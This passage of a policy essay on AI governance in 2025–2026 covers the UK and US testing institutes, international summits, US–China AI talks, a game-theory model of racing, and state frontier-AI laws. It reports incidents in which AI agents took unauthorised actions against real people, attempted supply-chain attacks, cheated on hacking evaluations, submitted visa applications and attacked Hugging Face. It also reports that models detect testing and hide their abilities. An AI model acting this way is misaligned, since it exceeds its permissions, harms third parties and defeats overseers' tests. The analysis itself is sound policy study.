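Testing has also become a source of danger. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents under the AI Security Institute's supervision took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its security and, on 23 October, published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The government announced the extra £120 million on the same day. The institute is probably more trustworthy for reporting its own accident publicly, but the incident weakens any assumption that expert bodies don't add to the risks they study.

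### Inspectors without a law

Ministers have so far declined to give the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government would do so, the minister praised the institute's research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

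A year later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, compared the institute's work with that of the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until the state employed people who could enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) concluded that protection requires institutions with deep expertise as well as laws, and he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

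The comparison helps defenders because it explains why technical staff matter. But Britain has taken the opposite order with AI. The four inspectors of 1833 had a law to apply and thousands of mills to cover, whereas the institute has a hundred experts and no law on frontier models. If Parliament passes one, it will not have to spend years finding people who understand the subject, and that could become the institute's greatest achievement.

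Relying on companies' goodwill might also make the institute reluctant to criticise them. Taylor's article in *The House* magazine, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. But this reliance has not stopped the institute from publishing unfavourable findings. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test in November. Two months earlier it had reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Dependence on voluntary access may still affect which recommendations the institute is willing to make.

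### The American centre

The United States set up its own AI safety institute soon after Britain's, and the two worked closely at first. In November and December 2024 they published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2025 the new Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name, as Britain had done.

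CAISI survived, although few Democrats had defended it, and it continued to work with the British. In July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. The finding is useful, but an administration worried about competition with China would have wanted it anyway. CAISI has staff, access and published findings, but there is little public evidence that any of these has changed an American company's plans.

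Both institutes survived by attaching themselves to national security, which suggests that lasting advice needs to serve a concern that governments of every party share. Leicht had warned that a new name would fool nobody unless the agenda also changed. Both agendas did shift somewhat, towards crime, hacking and foreign models, and testing continued.

### Assessments by many countries

Expert advice between governments has produced more reports than decisions. The oldest of these reports is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The British institute coordinated the interim version of May 2024, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026. Its main contribution is a shared account of the evidence, which officials in small countries could not have assembled themselves. Dobbe objects that the report does not explain how its risks were chosen, and this objection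 matters more as other bodies build on the report.

The United Nations now has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty experts from all five UN regions. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It also describes a problem for any strategy based on evidence: policymakers need scientific proof to govern AI well, but by the time the proof is clear it may be too late to act. Welcoming the report, António Guterres said that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand". The expert strategy rests on this premise, which leaves open whether the world will govern AI once it understands it.

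The design of the UN's AI panel shows how hard it is to make advice both independent and influential. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains the trade-off in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help to set the questions for the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, then review its drafts and approve its summaries. Each cycle takes six or seven years, but governments find it hard to disown the result. The AI panel reports every year and limits governments' involvement, because richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence.

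So the AI panel is faster and freer than the IPCC, and governments have less of a stake in its conclusions. But it is less independent of the industry than its founders wanted, since four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it has no models of its own to test and can draw only on what companies, institutes and academics choose to publish. On the evidence so far, it belongs at the bottom of the scale, though it first met only in March 2026. Its next report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

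The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the most revealing of these documents, is a list of research priorities that came out of a meeting in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. Agreement between American and Chinese companies was an achievement in 2026. But they agreed on what to study, which commits nobody to slow down, and the document presents this research as something participants can do with little or no loss of competitive advantage.

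Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods are not enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to make developers use them. Sexual images of real people and children are the clearest example. Researchers know how to filter abusive material out of training data and how to detect it afterwards, but companies still need to be persuaded or required to adopt common standards.

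Critics of the expert strategy have said much the same for years, so it is striking to find it in a consensus document by experts. Its lead writers included Stephen Casper, who had already argued that the field neglected institutions, and a member of ControlAI's staff contributed, but company employees also put their names to it. If the document is right, officials and developers had good advice on these incidents and did not follow it, and more advice would not have fixed that.

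Other dangers still call for more expertise. The Singapore Consensus reports that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Companies also use AI to supervise other AI, in ways that their staff may struggle to check. A government that required developers to pass safety tests would need tests that a model could not game, and nobody has fully reliable ones.

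### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn 2026 even the Trump administration was asking for an assessment of AI risk. On 4 October the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

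The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

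The administration was now asking scientists whether people could control AI models, though its vice president had dismissed the word "safety" in Paris. Leicht, in explaining why the expert strategy had stopped working, had allowed for such a change after a shock. There had been several shocks, including security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

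Official demand for expert assessment has returned, but the AI safety community is not the obvious supplier. The White House turned to a council appointed by the president, under a task force led by an intelligence chief, and the companies have a large role in the arrangement. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) explains that the task force exists to carry out an accord with six developers, and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. That would differ from Sunak's aim in 2023, when he wanted officials who could test the companies' claims.

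The task force can also warn companies more easily than it can compel them. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate being told late about incidents, and that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system for companies to report hacks and jailbreaks. But participants discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which leaves companies free to break it if they accept the embarrassment. The science advisers have not yet delivered their study, so the task force has so far shown only that the government wants advice.

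### Whether anyone gave something up

No public case clearly meets the test of sacrifice. The companies that opened their models to Britain in 2023 gave up some secrecy, but they gained a friendly government and free testing. OpenAI spent some effort repairing GPT-5.5's safeguards, but it would have wanted to do that anyway once it knew they had failed. Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos and later to pause releases, and OpenAI itself decided to pause its training. Both companies employ many people from the AI safety community, so these decisions may show another kind of expert influence, but they support the case for working inside companies more than for advising governments.

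Defenders can reply that the effects of the best advice may never become public. The British institute says its close relationships with developers help it support their safety decisions. If a company delayed a release for a month after a worrying private test, neither side would have much reason to announce it. This may well have happened, but the possibility is a poor basis for trust, because an outsider would see the same thing if the companies ignored all of the institute's advice.

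The best evidence for the expert strategy is that what it built has lasted. Britain's institute kept running after the prime minister who founded it left office and the word "safety" went out of fashion, and by late 2026 it could build a test that one OpenAI model failed and the next passed. The best evidence against the strategy is that no expert body in Britain or the United States had the legal power to stop a release because of what it found, so OpenAI could release the newer model regardless.

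### What would have happened anyway

Comparing Britain with other countries can't show how much difference the advocates made in 2023, because several of those countries copied Britain. Britain would probably have had some official body testing AI by the end of 2026 whatever Hogarth or the signatories of the extinction statement had done. ChatGPT had already alarmed many governments by 2023, and intelligence agencies would eventually have noticed that models could hack.

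Without the advocates, Britain might have set up its institute much later. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, the institute had been testing models for more than two years, and even its experienced staff needed five months to prepare Zero Energy. An agency founded in a hurry that April would still have been recruiting. The advocates' most plausible contributions are this head start of perhaps a couple of years and the institute's attention to loss of control. A body grown from the cybersecurity agencies alone might have left that subject to the companies, and one grown from Lawrence's board might have done more about harms that AI was already causing.

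The institute may also have made regulation less likely. A minister under pressure to act on AI can point to a hundred experts and rising budgets, and may find it easier to put off a difficult law. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and in September 2026 ControlAI's supporters were still asking for them. But Labour might have broken that promise even without the institute, since it also wanted investment from the companies the rules would bind.

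## Was international cooperation available?

A British law on frontier models would not stop developers in California or Hangzhou from training them, so the AI safety community pursued agreements between states. Critics disagree about why so little restraint has followed. Some think advocates failed to win an agreement that governments might have accepted, while others think Washington and Beijing would never have accepted one. Both can be partly right, because governments have accepted some kinds of agreement more readily than others. They readily sign statements of concern, and the United States and China have slowly agreed to talk about risks, but neither country has publicly offered to limit its own development.

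### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | To identify shared risks from frontier AI and develop policies on them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies separately | Governments would work on common thresholds for severe risks; companies would publish safety policies |
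| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, without the United States or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | To spread the benefits of AI and cooperate voluntarily |

Every promise in the table was voluntary. The Bletchley declaration was still a diplomatic success, because the United States and China both signed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But China was not part of the smaller group of governments at Bletchley that agreed with companies on testing models before release.

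The Seoul summit came closest to setting real limits. Sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. Twenty-seven governments agreed to work on common thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris. These would have been more useful than the companies' own, because no company could have changed them alone. The Paris summit produced none. This is the best evidence that advocates missed something achievable, since the governments had already agreed to do the work. But in the nine months between the summits, Americans had elected Donald Trump, and France, the host, was keen to attract investment in AI.

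The summits gradually focused less on safety. The official title of the Seoul meeting already left out the word "safety", and the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France then called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India chose the AI Impact Summit. Britain, which had started the series, refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the text had too little on national security. In New Delhi, leading developers pledged to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These pledges are useful, but they would not make a developer hold back a dangerous model.

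The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the promises became weaker. Inviting more countries explains much of this. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that many poorer countries care more about access to computing power and training data than about regulating models they don't make. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

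The United Nations opened another forum for cooperation in July 2026, when its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva. The General Assembly had created the dialogue and the UN's scientific panel together. Every member state can take part, including small countries that would not be heard in talks between great powers. Governments use the dialogue to compare experience and discuss cooperation, but they cannot make binding rules there. Chatham House also warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to reduce a text to whatever the least willing member will accept.

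### What Trump and Xi agreed

The most important talks took place outside both series. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but issued no joint statement and announced no second round. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi went a little further at a three-day summit in Washington. Both governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government's English text had "AI". The White House also wrote that the next exchange would occur "by" November, while the Chinese text had "in" November.

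*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese government evidently did not use in its own announcement. This difference matters less than it seems, because Trump uses the term for AI in general. The American text is therefore not evidence that the leaders discussed machines far more capable than people.

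Both texts left out the details a channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. The Chinese statement was one page long, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Two months later, the governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

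Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of the substance of the talks. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reports that before the summit he proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong news report, adds that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, and gave runaway AI agents and non-state actors as examples. In November he said the governments would also exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow development, and in September China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow down.

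Other American officials wanted to keep the dialogue small. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position rules out the international regime that many advocates hoped would grow from a modest channel between two states.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, so it may have happened at the regional summit there. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in the city for an hour on 19 November. But five days later, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate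 session or its results by early December.

Trump and Xi discussed AI, but their governments gave different accounts of what the two leaders had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second statement is much narrower than the first. China's foreign ministry said Xi had called for keeping AI under human control, but it described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

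### Why the two governments started talking

Advocates can point to years of unofficial contact between scientists. From October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Bessent's worry about runaway agents resembles theirs, but he could also have got it from the news, because he mentioned an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

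Public alarm may also have helped. Prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks before the Washington summit, and an AI agreement gave both leaders a result to present. But alarm in September cannot have started the talks, because Bessent was already discussing AI guardrails with China in May. He told CNBC then that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he intended to start from American practices and values and "then roll those out to the world". He also expected other American companies to make jumps in capability like the one Anthropic had made with Mythos.

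The most direct evidence therefore points to state interest. Scientists had been meeting since 2023, but their governments held only one round of official talks in the first two and a half years. In the spring of 2026, AI models became much better at hacking, and the governments began talking again. Even so, the scientists may have supplied ideas that officials took up only once they felt uncertain, as Haas's theory of expert influence predicts.

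Negotiators' drafts and briefing papers could show whether officials borrowed definitions from the scientists' statements or took advice from people who had attended the scientists' meetings. How the two countries use the channel would be even better evidence. If they mainly want protection from criminals and terrorists, they will probably report attacks by outsiders and keep quiet about accidents in their own laboratories. A protocol that made each government report the escape of its own models would be closer to what the scientists wanted. If the leaders were mostly responding to public alarm, the dialogue should fade when press coverage declines.

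### When racing is the best reply

A simple model helps explain why governments will discuss incidents but not limits. Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their most advanced AI development or to race. The numbers below show how much each government likes each outcome, with State A's score first.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
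| **State A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains its AI development, state A gets a payoff of 3 by restraining its own and 4 by racing, because racing gives it a decisive lead. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Better relations between the two leaders would not change this. An incident channel is much easier to agree on, because a state can join one and keep racing.

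Verification lowers the expected reward for cheating. Suppose both states promise restraint, but A secretly races. Inspectors catch A with probability *p*, early enough for B to start racing too. A gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, for an average of 4 − 3*p*. Keeping its promise would get A 3, so restraint is better whenever *p* is greater than one-third.

Inspectors who catch only 40% of cheating would be good enough here, but the rate needed depends heavily on how much a government values sole possession of superintelligence. If that value is 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 9*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of being caught, and inspectors need to catch it about 78% of the time. People who promise the winner a decisive advantage therefore make an agreement harder to police, even if they exaggerate.

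Believing that AI is dangerous has the opposite effect. A government that expected to lose control of whatever it built might value winning the race at 2. It would then prefer to hold back as long as its rival did, even without inspectors. Critics of racing think the real payoffs look more like this, and expert advice could in principle persuade both governments that they do.

In the model, a state whose rival is already racing does worse by restraining itself than by racing, and neither inspectors nor fear would change that. Each government therefore needs some assurance that the other will start restraining at the same time. It also has to be able to restrain its own companies, which the model assumes it can do. The United States has no federal law limiting frontier training, and Trump has called his accord with developers only morally binding. An American president who promised Xi restraint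 might struggle to deliver it for long without help from Congress.

### The Baruch Plan

American officials faced a version of this problem in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. The plan grew out of a report by advisers including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. An international authority would have owned or managed everything dangerous, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. This would have made inspection simpler, because only the authority could lawfully have run such a plant. Inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have needed to work out whether its purpose was peaceful.

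Baruch added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

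Good technical advice and a large majority did not help, because the Soviet Union, one of the two states whose agreement was essential, thought the transition would leave it exposed. It would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to make more. Stalin was already trying to build a bomb and may well have refused any plan that involved inspections, however fair the timetable.

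The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946, whereas it leads in AI by some months. But freezing AI at today's level would preserve that lead, and Chinese officials could object much as the Soviets objected to the timetable in the Baruch Plan. A limit set well above either country's best models would be easier to accept, since both could still reach it. But it would not constrain them until they reached it, which may be too late if the dangerous level is lower than the drafters thought.

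### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House argued in 2026 that effective governance of AI may emerge only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse for politicians than coordination. In its view, the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, while China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. International bodies have little power to enforce anything. The companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, and governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence.

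The claim about American incentives is the weakest part of this argument. A domestic law would not restrain Chinese developers, and Trump has said he fears that regulation could leave America behind China. Chatham House's claim about inspections is stronger, although inspectors might be able to count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing any model weights.

Some of the barriers are also less permanent than the word "structural" suggests. Biden's government signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, but Trump's refused to sign the one in Paris. An election had changed what American diplomats could agree to, which supports the critics who think advocates neglected domestic politics. But even Biden's government imposed few binding constraints on developers at home and never proposed a binding international limit on training. Advocates probably lost a chance to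 get common risk thresholds after Seoul, but there is little sign that they could ever have secured an enforceable cap on training that included China.

If Chatham House is right about crises, there is a strong case for preparing agreements before one happens. Frightened leaders may be willing to act for only a few weeks, which is too short to train inspectors or agree on what to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing proposals and sets out a conditional treaty. Countries that joined would require close oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, a power that the British and American institutes don't have today.

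The treaty begins with computing power because governments can detect and count it. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so a government can also deny others access to them. American export controls may gradually make that harder by pushing China to build its own supply chain, although Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind.

Campaigners and researchers disagree about where to set the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³, so the strictest proposal would cover models far weaker than any that now worry governments. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years developers can train an equally capable model with a ninth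 of the computing power. Some proposals would therefore have states review the threshold at least annually. Experts also disagree about whether to count the computing power that developers use after the first stage of training, including for reinforcement learning.

The hardest question is who has the burden of proof before a pause. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two answers. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests whose results would convince anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps novices make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, as it was after the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, development continues if the burden is on policymakers and stops if it is on developers. A treaty that didn't settle this would probably fail when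 it was needed.

Chinese and Western experts have also written proposals together. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several European universities. They reported that recorded AI incidents had risen from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so it partly measures how much journalists write about AI.

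Their joint report shows that experts from both sides can agree on the need for shared rules. But it recommends a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking. This is close to China's position, and the World Internet Conference is based in Beijing. Kratsios has rejected global governance outright. The United States is unlikely to accept a plan so close to China's position, even in a crisis.

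Smaller preparations would have a better chance, because they could fit into the arrangement both governments have already accepted. Trump and Xi's channel needs a shared definition of an incident, a list of what an alert should contain and a procedure for checking that an alert is genuine, and experts could draft all three. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

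## Whether public concern becomes law

An American promise of restraint would need Congress's backing, and supporters of mass politics think worried voters could get Congress to act. Several states have regulated frontier AI since 2025, and in November 2026 AI was a prominent issue in a national election for the first time, so there is now some evidence to test this view.

### Support and salience

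*Trump and AI*, a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether people put safety or innovation first in AI. Respondents chose safety by 76% to 12%. Republicans chose it nearly as often as Democrats (73% against 80%), which is unusual in American politics. But the question was easy to answer, because respondents could choose safety without giving up faster growth or a lead over China. The result suggests that few voters would object to a safety law, but not that they would turn against a politician who blocked one.

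AI comes much lower when people have to rank issues. In an NBC News poll in October, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

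Senior congressional staff expected much the same. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, 93% of them named inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 6% named AI or data centres. This matters because legislators respond to what they believe voters care about.

In NBC's exit poll, by contrast, 56% of voters called the issue a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is compatible with NBC's October result, because the October question allowed only one answer, whereas a voter can have several major factors. Accounts differ on what the exit poll question covered. Gage describes it as covering "AI and data centers", but Reason describes it as being about AI data centres, and so does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) in reporting a similar result from its own exit poll. If the question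 was only about data centres, we can infer little from the answers about how voters see AI models.

CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but their opposition didn't outweigh their party loyalty, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Reason argues that the 3% figure understates the issue, because voters' main worry about data centres is that they will raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the top concern in the same poll. This is plausible, and the worry about prices gives candidates a good reason to attack data centres. But cheaper electricity would satisfy these voters even if nobody limited what the companies trained.

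### What SB 1047 would have required

California came close to enacting such limits in 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote SB 1047 with the support of the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode and an economic-justice group. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. After some amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

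The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer also had to hire outside auditors every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers.

SB 1047 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. If a violation led to serious harm, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. Activists who remember the bill mainly for its safety plans and audits underrate it, because a court, and not only the company, could have decided whether a release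 had been too dangerous.

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Experts and their allies had pushed for the bill, but other experts, notably the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had argued against it. Voters broadly favoured it, but there is no sign that the veto hurt Newsom politically.

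### The vote against the moratorium

Opponents of state regulation then tried to stop all the states at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium to tie it to federal broadband money, so that it could stay in a budget bill.

Forty state attorneys general had already objected to the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors joined them in June. The key senator was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had recently given musicians legal protection against AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted such laws and those on child safety, but her allies attacked it and she abandoned it within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

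That margin exaggerates the Senate's opposition to the moratorium. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was certain to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Two days earlier, its supporters were still negotiating how long it should last.

Child-safety campaigners, the music industry and governors who wanted to keep their powers did the most to defeat the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. AI safety groups also lobbied against it, but the exceptions Senator Blackburn sought had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Public hostility to technology companies made it easier for senators to side with the moratorium's opponents. The vote left states free to regulate AI developers but imposed no requirements itself.

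### The state laws that passed

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, how California should regulate frontier AI. Their final report in June 2025 favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it a year after vetoing the old one.

SB 53's main duties fall on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

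The law lets the state fine a company for breaking its own published framework, but it doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. A voluntary promise is therefore enforceable for as long as the company keeps it in the framework. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, and the law allows such a change if the company publishes and explains it.

New York's RAISE Act, by state legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, started out stronger. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature replace most of the text with something close to California's law. The new text dropped the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fine for a first violation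 to $1 million. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California normally requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reported in November that the state had opened registration for large developers.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will begin in 2028 and should make it harder for a company to publish one set of safety practices and follow another.

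California's fines are small compared with what SB 1047 would have allowed. If a company spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused serious harm. California can now fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full law.

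Experts supplied most of the content of these laws. Encode and other allied groups lobbied for them, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Public concern may have made governors reluctant to reject AI regulation altogether, but voters were not following the difference between a ban on dangerous releases and a duty to publish a framework. That is probably one reason New York could drop the ban from its law without much protest. The state laws are good evidence that experts and organised allies can get frontier regulation passed, but much weaker evidence that mass politics can.

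### Preemption and the proposed ban

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn of 2025 but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

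In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) considered it untenable by October 2026 to propose overriding state laws without offering an equivalent federal standard. They attributed this to a series of incidents involving rogue AI and the public reaction to them. The Trahan–Obernolte draft had offered such a standard and had still lost the support of safety groups. As of early December, Congress had passed no preemption law, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois stood.

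Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to go much further than the state laws, which mostly require developers to report on what they are doing. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

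With the bill, populist politicians with large followings took up the call for a prohibition, which AI safety campaigners had been making for a year. The bill hasn't become law. An article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), argued that the bill's list of precursors covers systems already in use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

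### Who spent what in the midterms

The midterms gave both sides a chance to influence who will decide on such bills. Gage, using a tracker run by the publication Transformer, counts $27.9 million spent by industry-aligned super PACs up to 6 November and $44.4 million by those that favour regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. These figures predate the committees' post-election reports, which were due on 3 December.

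| Network | Main funders | Aim | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
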